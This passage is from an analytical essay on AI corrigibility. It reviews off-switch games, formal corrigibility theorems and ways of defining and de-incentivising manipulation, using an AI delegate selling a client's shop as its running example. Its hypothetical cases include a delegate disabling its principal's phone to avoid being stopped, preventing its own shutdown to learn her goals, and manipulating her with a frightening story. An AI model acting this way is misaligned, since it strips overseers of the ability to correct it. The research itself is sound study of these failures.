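Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* suggests that all this behaviour might follow from one compact principle. An AI would reason as if it were incomplete and as if something outside it should make the final decision. The principle would not depend on the details of human values, so aliens could use the same one to build a corrigible AI. If such a principle exists, step 5 is wrong, because a delegate could be safe to correct while knowing almost nothing about what is good for people.

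LessWrong's reference page, also called *Corrigibility*, explains that the principle would rule out an AI working out how its programmers would correct it and then making the correction itself. Even if Nadia's delegate is sure that she would change 8% to 5%, it should show her the figure and let her change it. A delegate that follows its prediction of her considered preference could skip this step, whereas a corrigible one allows for the possibility that its prediction is wrong.

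Christiano thinks there is perhaps a 50% chance that people can state a clean concept of corrigibility in advance, but he doesn't think developers need one. He thinks an AI could learn to reason corrigibly from people who supervise its reasoning step by step. Yudkowsky would not rely on anything that researchers can't write down and check, because an AI might seem corrigible while it was less intelligent than people, then reconsider the same principle once it became more intelligent and behave in ways nobody foresaw. Christiano replies that corrigibility would shape how the AI reasons rather than being a rule it could examine and reinterpret. But in a comment on Armstrong's post, he agreed that nobody had defined corrigibility precisely or found a training method that would ensure it.

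Jeremy Gillen argues in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) that repeated testing isn't enough to make an AI reliably correctable. Gillen compares developers to shipbuilders who can test only on a lake. They can find and fix leaks, but a ship that must survive ten years at sea also needs a builder who understands storms and rust. AI developers can likewise remove every fault that shows up in tests, but they know much less about what an AI will do after it has carried out large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own motives. Training away a visible fault may also teach the AI only to pass the test.

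Gillen gives the example of an AI that might defer to an imagined overseer only when it thinks the overseer knows more than it does. A delegate could behave the same way. In early tests, Nadia knows more about her own life than the delegate does, so it defers to her and looks corrigible. Once it has read 20 years of her emails, it may conclude that it knows better and stop deferring, even though nobody has changed its goals.

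A commenter asked why an AI couldn't notice such a change beginning and warn people. Gillen concedes that it could, especially if the change is gradual, but expects many changes of mind to be too quick or too messy to catch. Some people who had been more hopeful now accept the argument. Herd wrote in the comments that there "really isn't much of a basin". Harms now says that the image of a basin obscures a difficulty, which is that an AI that behaves almost corrigibly may need a completely different design to become fully corrigible.

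These worries mostly concern AI systems that can do research on themselves. They weaken the claim that rough corrigibility will improve by itself, but a delegate selling a shop could still be reliable enough if its developers tested it on sales much like Nadia's.

Byrnes raises a more basic doubt in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026). He argues that the everyday idea of control treats a person's will as having no causes, so the better an AI understands what causes Nadia's wishes, the less sense it can make of leaving a decision to her will alone. He also notes that corrigibility depends on a distinction between counsel and manipulation that nobody has defined. Harms's stopgap was to penalise the AI for making a person's values differ from what they would be if it did nothing. Such a delegate might hesitate to tell Nadia how often buyers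 default, in case that changed what she wanted.

### What the formal results prove

Two recent papers prove theorems about corrigible agents. Nayebi (2026) presents corrigibility as a more "universally neutral" target than the whole of human morality. The agent has five separate scores, for deference, keeping the off switch available, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing its task, in that order of priority. The weights are so far apart that no gain on a lower-priority score can make up for a loss on a higher-priority one. If Nadia tells her delegate to stop, the extra $27,000 from B cannot outweigh her instruction.

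Nayebi's first theorem covers a single decision in which the AI can act, wait for a person's verdict or shut down, and neither side sees the whole situation. It proves that an agent with these scores is exactly corrigible in that setting. A later theorem extends the guarantee to many steps and to agents that create other agents. It allows for imperfectly learned scores and imperfect planning, and limits the probability that the agent will break one of the safety rules.

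The top two scores require almost no theory of what is good for Nadia. The fourth, low impact, requires some, because everything the delegate does has effects and somebody must choose which ones count. Selling half a shop is a large change in a person's life, and low impact ranks above the task, so the delegate has a reason not to sell unless its designers decide that a sale she asked for doesn't count. The comparison between A and B falls under the task score, which ranks last. The theorems therefore show that a delegate's view of what is good for Nadia need not make it disobey her, but they don't show how it should form that view.

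Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) considers an AI that can accept or ignore requests to stop. It gets no reward for stopping, so it does best to ignore them. If developers prevent it from ignoring requests, its best choice is to disconnect the channel that carries them. Developers can't list every trick of this kind, so Hudson changes the AI's goal instead. For each action, the AI predicts the reward it would have received if it could have ignored the request without penalty, and then receives that amount even if it stops.

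Suppose Nadia's delegate scores one point for every $1,000 of present value, and knows that she would call off a sale to B.

| What the delegate does | Original score | Transformed score |
|---|---|---|
| Arranges a sale to B and stops when she calls | 0 | 227 |
| Arranges a sale to B after disabling her phone | 227 | 227 |
| Arranges a sale to A, which she allows | 200 | 200 |

Under the original goal, the delegate does better by disabling her phone than by taking any honest action. Under the transformed goal, disabling the phone gains the delegate nothing, so a tiny bonus would be enough to make it leave the phone alone. Hudson proves that the method produces a corrigible version of any goal that can have one, without making the AI worse at pursuing that goal.

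This kind of corrigibility contains even less of a theory of the good than Nayebi's ranking, because the original goal can be anything, so it does nothing to improve a bad goal. If the delegate's goal is a high rating from Nadia, the corrigible version will still frighten her with the story of the ruined seller. It has no reason to resist if she tells it to stop, but she doesn't, because she is grateful to it for finding A. Corrigibility of this kind helps Nadia only with mistakes that she, or someone acting for her, can notice.

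### Who then has to be wise

When Nadia decides to put $200,000 into her brother's restaurant, a corrigible delegate shows her the value of B, tells her that she may lose most of the money, and sells to A. Some theories of well-being imply that it has helped her harm herself, but it doesn't have to know whether they are true, because the decision is Nadia's. Corrigibility is meant to leave the decision to her, and only someone who thinks the delegate should have prevented the sale would see that as a defect.

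That defence is weaker when the principal's mistakes affect other people. In one of Potham and Harms's cases, the principal orders a pamphlet denying the Holocaust. The AI refuses and offers accurate history instead, and they count this as a failure of corrigibility. To limit who can give such orders, they propose certifying principals for technical competence, "ethical grounding" and the ability to make decisions. They also propose technical limits that would block certain harmful actions whatever the principal says.

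These safeguards require value judgements again, since an examiner has to know what a good decision looks like and somebody has to list the forbidden harms. These judgements can be much coarser than a view of what is good for Nadia. A rule against helping to poison people doesn't depend on whether she should back her brother. People can also debate the rules in public and change them, which they can't do with a private estimate inside her delegate. But Nadia would be unlikely to accept an exam in how to run her own life as a condition of hiring a delegate.

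Nadia may not be the principal. In the tests Potham and Harms propose, the principal tells the AI how to treat third parties, for instance to be helpful, harmless and honest with users, and can change those orders later. If a company is the principal and Nadia is a user, a perfectly corrigible AI would let the company correct it in ways she would hate, such as making it steer her towards a favoured buyer. Nadia can correct the delegate only if the company gives up some of that control or the law takes it away. Otherwise the company decides what "helpful" means, and so takes over the judgement in step 4.

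Some critics therefore think that developers should not try to make very powerful AI corrigible. A government, an army or the winners of a fierce struggle for power might end up controlling it, and the critics would rather trust an AI with good values of its own. They also worry that a model trained on human writing will react to constant distrust much as a person would, and try to escape. But an AI that can refuse everyone has to have the right values without anybody's help, which is the most demanding form of value alignment. The disagreement is smaller for today's models. These critics can accept that the models are not yet competent to make many decisions and should leave those to people.

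## Does uncertainty make a delegate defer?

A corrigible delegate accepts Nadia's corrections because its developers built it to. Some researchers hope that uncertainty would give a delegate its own reason to accept them. If it wants whatever is good for Nadia but is unsure what that is, her opinion is useful evidence, so it should ask her before acting and stop when she objects. On this view, step 4 is true, because the delegate needs some estimate of what is good for her to be uncertain about. Step 5 is false, because a poor estimate may be safe if the delegate knows how poor it is.

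### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this idea in a game between a robot and a human. The robot is considering a single action and has three choices. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch, it can switch itself off, or it can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims for the best outcome for the human, but only she knows how good the action would be for her.

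Suppose that offer A has expired and Nadia's delegate is deciding whether to sign B. If it doesn't sign, she keeps her half of the shop, which counts as 0. The delegate thinks there is a 70% chance that B would suit her, which would be worth 50 points, and a 30% chance that she would hate depending on the buyer for 20 years, which would be worth −60. Signing without asking is therefore worth

0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 60 = 17.

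If the delegate asks, and Nadia always knows which case is hers, she approves B when it is worth 50 and refuses it when it is worth −60. Asking is then worth 0.7 × 50, or 35. This is 18 points more than doing B without asking, because her refusals prevent an expected loss of 0.3 × 60.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds in general. If the human always chooses what is better for her, asking is never worse for the robot than acting or switching itself off. Asking is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly, even if it is 99% sure that the action is good. The reasoning is the same as for a standard result in decision theory, that free information can't make a decision worse on average. The result depends on the robot treating a refusal as evidence that the action is bad. A delegate that regarded Nadia's refusal as a random event, like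 a power cut, would learn nothing from it and would have no reason to ask.

Real people make mistakes. If Nadia gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth

0.7 × 50 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 60 × e = 35 − 53e.

This is more than 17 as long as e is below about 0.34, so the delegate would ask her even if she were wrong a third of the time.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows the human's error rate to differ between good and bad actions. In Nadia's case, asking gains 18 points times the share of bad deals she refuses, and loses 35 points times the share of good deals she refuses. If she approves everything, the delegate does equally well whether it asks or not. If she refuses every bad deal but also 55% of the good ones, asking is worth 15.75 points, which is 1.25 less than signing without her, so the delegate signs. It therefore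 has more reason to bypass a stubborn principal than an agreeable one, even though only the stubborn one would have objected.

### How confidence ends the asking

After reading more of Nadia's emails, the delegate may become more confident that B would suit her.

| Delegate's confidence that B suits her | Value of signing unasked | Value of asking | It asks if her error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
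| 70% | 17 | 35 − 53e | 34% |
| 95% | 44.5 | 47.5 − 50.5e | 6% |
| 99% | 48.9 | 49.5 − 50.1e | 1.2% |

Nadia is just as reliable in the last row as in the first. Only the delegate's confidence in its own view of her good has changed, and it defers less as that confidence grows, whether or not the confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with no doubt has no reason to defer to anyone who might make a mistake. In their example, it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool to show the child a big red off switch. But a delegate that is sure enough about B will treat Nadia like the toddler. Wängberg and colleagues note that if a robot thinks someone is too irrational to know what is good for her, it won't let her decide, even though its whole purpose is to benefit her.

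Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, worked out exactly where deference ends if the robot's estimate follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. They assume that the human is more likely to approve an action the better it is for her, with a parameter β that measures how random her choices are. The robot defers only if

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

Because σ is squared, halving the delegate's uncertainty cuts the randomness it will tolerate by three quarters. With a mean of 17 and a standard deviation of 50, the delegate would ask Nadia even if she approved a deal worth 50 points only 66% of the time. With the same mean and a standard deviation of 25, it would ask only if she approved such a deal at least 94% of the time.

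They also found that two agents that would each defer alone may not defer when both are acting. The agents still defer if the values of their actions add up, but may not if the actions affect each other. This would matter if Nadia had one delegate selling the shop and another managing her savings, since whether she can afford to wait for B's payments depends on what the second delegate does with her savings.

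Keeping the delegate uncertain is an obvious remedy, but making a robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants also makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. A delegate that has no idea what Nadia wants will ask her about everything and have nothing sensible to propose.

The opposite mistake may be easier to make. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the human sends the robot a list of her preferences, such as which of two risotto recipes she likes better. The robot estimates her tastes from the list, then decides whether to try a new recipe, do nothing or leave the choice to her. The researchers simulated this 1,000 times, with 30 somewhat unreliable comparisons each time. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of her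 tastes never deferred. Robots that also tracked how wrong the estimate might be deferred in some simulations. The researchers liken the single estimate to the output of an ordinary neural network. A delegate that keeps only such an estimate could be badly wrong about Nadia and still have no reason to ask her, because it cannot represent doubt.

Benavoli and colleagues also proved that if communication has any downside, a robot without uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational human. A small downside can also stop a delegate that has some doubt. In the table, at 95% confidence, asking a Nadia who never errs is worth only 3 points more than signing without asking her. If answering would take more than 3 points' worth of her time and worry, the delegate will not ask.

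*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* also discusses this drawback. In CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot learns a person's goals by interacting with her. The post gives the example of a household robot that asks before picking up a mug, rinsing a plate or touching a cushion. Such a robot would be harmless but practically useless. The post also notes that the original game lasts only one round. With more rounds, a delegate that hears "switch off" may drop B but stay on, because it might have a better idea later. Letting Nadia answer "wait" as well as "yes" or "switch off" largely fixes this. When the agents in the post fail, they mostly pause or wait for more information, and they are unlikely to carry out a plan that the human has just rejected. For Nadia, a delegate that stays on against her orders but leaves the shop alone is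 a much smaller problem than one that sells it.

### Obeying less as it learns

Over a longer relationship, a delegate can also learn from Nadia's orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step and decides whether to follow it. The value of an action depends on its features, such as the price of a sale or how soon the money arrives, each weighted by how much the human cares about it. The human knows the weights, but the robot has to infer them from her orders. She usually orders the best action, but not always.

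They proved that the best possible robot always obeys if and only if the human is rational. With anyone else, it can sometimes do better by acting on what it has learned from that person's past orders. If 50 earlier orders show that Nadia wants the highest price, and she now accepts the lower of two otherwise identical bids, she has probably misread them. But as the robot learns her weights, it eventually obeys only the orders it already considers best. Disobedience eventually helps most with people who make the most mistakes, though the robot also takes longer to learn from their orders.

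All this assumes that the robot knows which features could matter. Suppose three buyers bid $190,000, $200,000 and $210,000, and Nadia orders a sale at $200,000 because that buyer will keep her mother's shop open. Her delegate looks only at prices, so it can infer only that she prefers more money or less. Neither preference makes the middle bid best, so the delegate will never follow her order, however often she repeats it.

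In simulations with 10 possible actions at each step, Milli and colleagues found that robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have and could do worse than robots that obeyed blindly. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to but performed as well as possible in the long run. Extra features can give a robot more ways to make sense of an order that looks wrong.

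This does make step 4 easier. A designer can list many things people might care about, including some Nadia has never mentioned, without deciding how much any of them should count. Her delegate then needs a broad idea of what could be good for her more than it needs a firm opinion about which of those things are good for her.

Milli and colleagues also suggest a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first few orders, ten in their simulation, and checks whether it can find weights that make each order the best choice. If it often can't, it assumes its model of the human is incomplete and keeps obeying. Robots with missing features did better with this test than without it. But ten orders from Nadia about rent and stock may reveal nothing about her mother or her brother, so the delegate could pass the test and still misunderstand her order about the sale. Milli and colleagues conclude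 that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now should err on the side of obedience.

### When the delegate doubts the wrong thing

Programming errors can also defeat the argument from uncertainty. In a game from Carey (2017), *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 point or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programmer has mistyped the minus as a plus, so the robot values the risky action at 2 + 52θ.

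The faulty robot is uncertain about θ, as the theory recommends, and it learns about θ from the human's orders. But its formula values the risky action at 2 or 54, depending on θ, and either value is higher than that of the safe action or switching off. Her order to stop can therefore change the robot's estimate of θ without changing what it does. In 5% of games, θ = 1 and the robot takes the risky action despite her order, losing 50 points each time. The average loss is 2.5 points per game, which is more than anyone can win in a single game.

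Uncertainty therefore protects Nadia only from errors about things the delegate is unsure of. Her delegate might be unsure how much she minds waiting for money but never consider that it has the sign wrong and is treating waiting as a benefit. Carey thinks that, to be safe, an AI would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that exact reasoning on that scale is intractable.

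Forcing the robot to stop on command solves the problem in Carey's simplest game. But if the faulty robot can take a route that avoids the off switch, it does. Rewarding it for switching off makes it switch off even when it is working properly. If the reward for stopping exactly matches the expected reward for continuing, a tiny gain or loss from avoiding the switch determines whether the robot avoids it. Even so, Carey would rather rely on one small, carefully checked stopping mechanism than on the hope that every part of a robot's beliefs and goals is free of errors.

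### Learning enough to stop asking

Even without a programming error, a delegate could respond to its uncertainty by learning more about Nadia instead of deferring to her. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* illustrates this with an AI that considers three goals equally likely to be the right one. When it starts to pursue one and sees its programmers heading for the off switch, it infers that this goal is wrong and that one of the others must be right.

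Nadia's delegate might think she wants wealth, independence or closeness to her family. It starts to maximise her wealth, and she moves to switch it off. The delegate then rules out wealth and gives independence and family a probability of one half each. The scores below, out of 10, are for whichever of the two she really wants.

| What the delegate does next | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Finds a compromise between independence and family | 5 |
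| Switches off and leaves Nadia to manage by herself | 7 |
| Prevents her from switching it off, finds out which she wants, then pursues it | 9 |

Switching off looks better than the compromise because Nadia, though less skilled than the delegate, knows what she is aiming for. Uncertainty could therefore give the delegate a reason to defer. The last option removes that reason, because a delegate that can find out what Nadia knows no longer needs her judgement. Even before it learns anything, foreseeing that it could is enough reason to keep itself running.

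Making the delegate's uncertainty permanent doesn't make it defer. If the delegate believes that nothing Nadia does could reveal what she wants, it has no reason to think she would choose well on her own. It averages over the things she might want and acts on the result.

Defenders of uncertainty reply that none of the three goals in Arbital's example is the one people have. If the right goal were among them and the AI reasoned well, its refusal to switch off would benefit people. A refusal would harm Nadia only if her delegate were both capable and wrong about her, which is a danger for almost any approach to alignment. On this view, the underlying problem is that the AI began with bad assumptions about what people might want. Commercial pressure could make the problem worse by favouring AI that acts effectively over AI that maintains accurate doubts.

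This diagnosis is probably right, but it means that most of the objection is right too. Many researchers want an off switch because they doubt that anyone can write a procedure for learning human values that gives the right answer even with unlimited evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone can't reveal an irrational person's wishes is one reason for that doubt. If a delegate stays safe only when its learning procedure is correct, its uncertainty can't protect people from an incorrect one. If developers did have a correct procedure, they could run it first and inspect the results, instead of letting a powerful agent make mistakes while it was still learning.

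Uncertainty could still be useful for a while. A delegate selling one shop is far from knowing everything about Nadia, and the science of how people make mistakes might improve as fast as AI does. But the delegate's deference can weaken before it knows everything. If Nadia errs more than 6% of the time, 95% confidence is enough for it to sign without her.

To keep deferring, an AI would have to believe that its own reasoning about people's goals will go wrong, even after it has taken this into account. An Arbital article compares this to a puzzle in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a man in Damascus that he will die whether he stays there or flees to Aleppo. The article suggests this as a topic for research and gives no method for building such an AI.

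### How would the delegate know that she is wrong?

In all these calculations, e is the chance that Nadia's answer is bad for her. To estimate e, the delegate has to compare her answers with her interests, so it needs some idea of her interests that doesn't come from her answers. A commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* argues that human irrationality does little harm if the AI knows exactly how people are irrational, but to know that about Nadia, her delegate would have to know which of her choices are mistakes.

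Suppose she thinks about B for a month and turns it down because she would rather keep her mother's shop than have the income. If her interests are whatever she wants after informed reflection, her answer is right more or less by definition, and e is close to 0. If financial security in old age is good for her whether she wants it or not, the delegate may count the same answer as an error. Both versions of the delegate play the off-switch game perfectly, but the first leaves the decision to her and the second may sign B without asking. The game doesn't determine which version is right about what is good for her.

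*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) shows that even slight doubt about a person's answers can lead an AI to act without asking. In its example, Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking it is worth 40 on average. Asking her first is worth 40.5 if her answer always reflects what she wants. But Rob might mishear her, or she might be lying or deceiving herself. If the chance of a misleading answer is above about 1.2%, Rob does better to book without asking.

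Rob may still be happy to hear Alice's opinion. At an error rate of 2%, Rob loses nothing by listening to her but will book the hotel whatever she says. So a delegate that asks Nadia many questions isn't necessarily deferring to her.

Neth also doubts that AI agents will always want to learn. The theorem that free information never hurts assumes that an agent maximises expected value and is certain it will interpret new evidence correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may prefer not to hear evidence that could mislead it. An agent that suspects it will misread the answer may also have reason not to ask, and any real machine has grounds to suspect this, because perfect updating quickly requires too much computation. These arguments are about idealised agents, and Neth concedes that nothing in current AI designs obviously corresponds to their decision rules. But the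 same is true of the theorem that uncertain agents defer, so we can't learn much from either about how a delegate built on a language model would treat Nadia.

Rob may sometimes be right not to ask, but Neth answers that this depends on Rob's starting beliefs about what people want. The off-switch game was supposed to spare developers from specifying human preferences correctly, but they must instead specify those starting beliefs correctly, which is presumably just as hard.

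The argument from uncertainty therefore relies on step 4. It weakens step 5, because an agent with honest doubts can do well with an incomplete view of someone's good, especially early on. But the delegate decides whether to defer by comparing its opinion of what is good for Nadia with its opinion of how well she judges that herself. If those opinions are wrong, the delegate may not have enough doubt to ask her.

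### What each of them knows

A delegate could have reason to act without asking even if Nadia never made a mistake. The original game assumes that the human knows everything the robot does. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, a woman wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and only her assistant knows which version the deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

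| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Her computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Her computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she has to decide without knowing which code it has. On the old system, she should refuse, because the average of +3 and −5 is negative. On the new one, she should approve, and the average result across both systems is 1 point. The assistant can do better by running the old code without asking and asking only about the new code, which can crash her computer. She then refuses the new code on the old system and approves it on the new one, and the average rises to 1.75. The result improves partly because she now knows that any code the assistant asks about is new.

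The person is perfectly rational here and the assistant shares her goals, so distrust doesn't explain why it fails to ask. The assistant could always defer to her without loss if it could tell her everything it knows, and it would never need to defer if she could tell it everything she knows. Between these extremes, better communication can reduce deference. Garber and colleagues constructed a game in which letting the assistant send one extra message changes its best policy from always deferring to almost never deferring.

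Nadia's delegate could therefore leave the sale entirely to her if she read everything it had learned about the buyer. She hired it partly to avoid that reading. A short summary may be enough for one sale, but then the delegate chooses what goes into it. The more Nadia tells the delegate about herself, the less it gains by leaving the final decision to her.

### A fixed duty to ask

Nadia could instead forbid her delegate to sign any contract for the shop without her approval, however confident it is. This rule is a narrower version of making corrigibility a goal in itself. The delegate would still estimate what B is worth to her, but neither that estimate nor its opinion of her judgement would affect who decides.

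Nayebi proposes an agent that ranks deference above its task, and explains in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) why deference shouldn't be just another item in a single score. The paper proves that no single reward function can guarantee every standard requirement of corrigibility if the agent only maximises its total reward. The proof covers situations in which the agent can be switched off for a reward of 0 but can also tamper with its reward, permanently replacing it with a larger one than it could earn honestly. Nayebi avoids this problem by using separate scores ranked by priority.

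By the delegate's own estimate, such a rule makes the expected result worse. At 95% confidence and an error rate of 20%, signing B unasked is worth 44.5 points and asking is worth 37.4, so obeying the rule loses 7.1. But if the delegate is overconfident, and B suits people like Nadia only 70% of the time, signing unasked is actually worth 17 and asking is worth 24.4, so the rule gains 7.4. With this error rate, following the rule does better than signing unasked whenever fewer than about 83% of the deals that delegates call 95% safe turn out well. Developers could compare delegates' confidence with how past sales turned out, although somebody would have to judge which sales had turned out well.

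If the reason for the rule is simply that the shop is Nadia's, no such calculation is needed. The rule then applies even to a delegate whose confidence is justified, so that delegate will sometimes have to let her refuse a deal that would have been good for her.

Someone also has to decide which actions the rule covers, because a delegate that asked about every email would be as useless as the robot that asks about cushions. Nadia could write a short list herself, such as contracts, payments above $1,000 and anything she can't undo. The list doesn't require a theory of what is good for her, but she will sometimes lose a deal that expires while she can't be reached. Some people, like the toddler in the car, can't safely hold the switch, and the delegate shouldn't decide who they are.

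A duty to ask also gives the delegate a reason to influence Nadia's answer. At 95% confidence and an error rate of 20%, the delegate expects 37.4 points if she decides freely and 44.5 if she is certain to approve. It can obey its rule by waiting for her answer and still talk her into B before she gives it.

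## Is a rule against manipulation enough?

A delegate that has to wait for Nadia's answer can still influence that answer. The natural remedy is to forbid it to deceive or manipulate her. If that worked, the delegate could keep trying to do what she wants, and nobody would need to take step 3 and tell it to serve her interests.

Manipulation is harder to forbid than deceit. An auditor can check for deceit by asking to see the valuation that the delegate claims to have, but true statements can also manipulate. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who tries to keep another person off a plane by telling them about recent crashes. The story of the ruined seller works the same way. A useful rule has to forbid that story and still let the delegate tell Nadia that buyers sometimes stop paying.

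### What philosophers count as manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of Irving, who fails to persuade Tonya with reasons and turns to other tactics. He might nag her, sulk, make her feel guilty, or dwell on whatever she fears about the option he dislikes. Most people would call these tactics manipulative, but philosophers haven't agreed on a definition that fits them all.

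Some say that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers hypnosis and subliminal advertising but none of Irving's tactics, because Tonya still thinks about what to do. If it means any influence that isn't an argument, it also covers graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for an interview.

In an influential account, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target doesn't notice and couldn't easily notice. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI, and looks for covert steering towards an objective that the user can't see. This would catch a delegate that secretly earned a commission from the buyer behind offer A. It is less clear whether it would catch the story about the ruined seller, since Nadia hears the story and may well guess that the delegate prefers A. Guilt trips aren't hidden either,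 which is why *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good but fallible proxy for manipulation.

Other definitions treat manipulation as trickery. In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals, and that a manipulator tries to make another person's fall short of them. A belief should be true, for example, and an emotion should suit the situation. This fits the ruined seller well, because dread is out of proportion to a 0.5% yearly chance of default. But deciding how much fear a 0.5% chance deserves is a value judgement, though a much smaller one than deciding which offer is better for Nadia. Defining manipulation as trickery also leaves out plain pressure such as nagging, so some philosophers define it as trickery or pressure, without explaining what the two have in common.

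Several definitions of manipulation would reintroduce step 4. Anne Barnhill defines it as influence that makes someone fall short of such ideals in ways typically not in their self-interest. Others hold that manipulation makes people respond worse to their reasons. The encyclopedia raises the question of which reasons these are. If they include everything that bears on Nadia's good, the delegate must know what her good is before it can tell whether it is manipulating her.

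A developer who wants to avoid that needs a definition based only on the method. Michael Klenk's comes close. He defines manipulators as those who don't care whether their influence shows the other person any reason to do what they want. Nadia's delegate fails this test if it tells the story because the story works, whether or not it applies to this buyer. The definition also suits machines because it doesn't require proof that the delegate meant harm.

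A rule about methods will sometimes forbid manipulation that would help. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. Many people would forgive him but wish he had found another way. A delegate under a strict rule would have to find another way or let her go back. Developers who adopt the rule accept such losses so that they don't have to judge when manipulation is good for someone.

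### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Micah Carroll, who also studied changing preferences, and colleagues sort the existing definitions of manipulation by four features. Each feature could help an auditor examine Nadia's delegate but has a drawback.

| Feature | What an auditor would ask | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Does the delegate score higher if it changes what Nadia believes or wants? | It may never act on the incentive, or it may manipulate without one by copying human writing |
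| Intent | Does it plan its words around their effect on her? | Researchers don't agree on how to detect such a plan |
| Covertness | Does she know how it is trying to influence her? | Asking her may prompt her to say that it influenced her, and its designers may not know how it does so |
| Harm | Is she worse off than she would have been without the influence? | Somebody has to decide what "worse off" means |

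Incentives are the most practical place to start, because developers control the training. A delegate that earns high ratings from Nadia has an incentive to influence her, and a longer relationship gives it more opportunities. Intent is harder to establish, but experiments could provide evidence. Suppose developers change a simulated Nadia so that the story about the ruined seller no longer frightens her. If the delegate switches to one about a buyer who died, it is probably choosing stories for the fear they cause.

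Harm is the feature that depends most on a theory of the good. One could compare Nadia's opinion of B with the opinion she would have formed naturally, but "naturally" could mean with no adviser at all, with an estate agent, or with only her brother to talk to. Choosing among these involves an implicit value judgement. Carroll and colleagues find the same difficulty with social media, where the absence of a recommendation system might mean a random feed, a chronological one, or no platform. European law still relies on harm. Under Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities are illegal only when they cause significant harm or are likely to. That standard is coarser than what is good for Nadia, but a court would still have to decide whether losing $27,000 is significant.

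Some researchers would avoid the question of harm by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues think this goes too far. A program that puts maths exercises in the best order for learning can't be useful without influencing what students believe. They note that people can consent to influence, as when someone asks a recommendation system to help them learn more maths. Nadia could likewise ask her delegate to teach her about present value. She would then decide for herself which kinds of influence are acceptable, at least among those she thinks of in advance.

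### Taking away the reward

Developers could also stop rewarding manipulation without defining it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to damage on purpose. Political beliefs are one of their examples, and Nadia's beliefs and wishes about the sale could be another. Her delegate can raise its rating by two routes:

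- the delegate's actions → the terms of the offers → Nadia's rating
- the delegate's actions → Nadia's beliefs and wishes → Nadia's rating

In diagrams like this, an agent can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows runs from its actions through that thing to its score. Farquhar and colleagues therefore cut the first arrow of the second route when they calculate the score. The delegate can still influence the real Nadia, but its score for an action *a* is now U(*a*, Z₀) instead of U(*a*, Zₐ). Here U is the rating, Zₐ is her beliefs and wishes after that action, and Z₀ is what they would have been if the delegate had followed some default behaviour.

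In their toy example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them. If the designers treat the person's position as delicate, they score the agent as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way. Similarly, if a friend's bad experience put Nadia off B, the delegate could take her new feelings into account, but it would get no credit for causing them itself.

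Suppose the default is to forward both offers without comment, and that Nadia would then take A and rate the sale 9.

| What the delegate does | Nadia's rating | Credit with the arrow cut |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards the offers, and she takes A | 9 | 9 |
| Tells her about the ruined seller, and she takes A with relief | 10 | 9 |
| Gets the buyer behind A to pay $210,000, and she takes A | 9.5 | 9.5 |
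| Explains that B is worth $227,000, and she takes B | 9.5 | 9 |

The delegate no longer gains from telling her the story, but it still gains from hard bargaining, and nobody has had to decide which offer is better for her. Unfortunately, the delegate doesn't gain from giving her the explanation either, because the calculation assumes that she never heard it and took A. If explaining takes any effort, the delegate does best not to explain.

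Choosing a more helpful default doesn't solve this. If the default is a full report on both offers, the calculation assumes that Nadia has read the report whether or not the delegate wrote one. Developers would have to require the report separately and decide what goes in it. They could instead treat only her feelings as delicate and let the delegate earn credit for changing her beliefs. The delegate would then have a reason to explain B, but also to invent a valuation, so it would need a rule against lying as well. And the developers would have to separate her dread of B from her belief that buyers default. Carroll and colleagues warn that an AI may not divide a person's mind the way people do.

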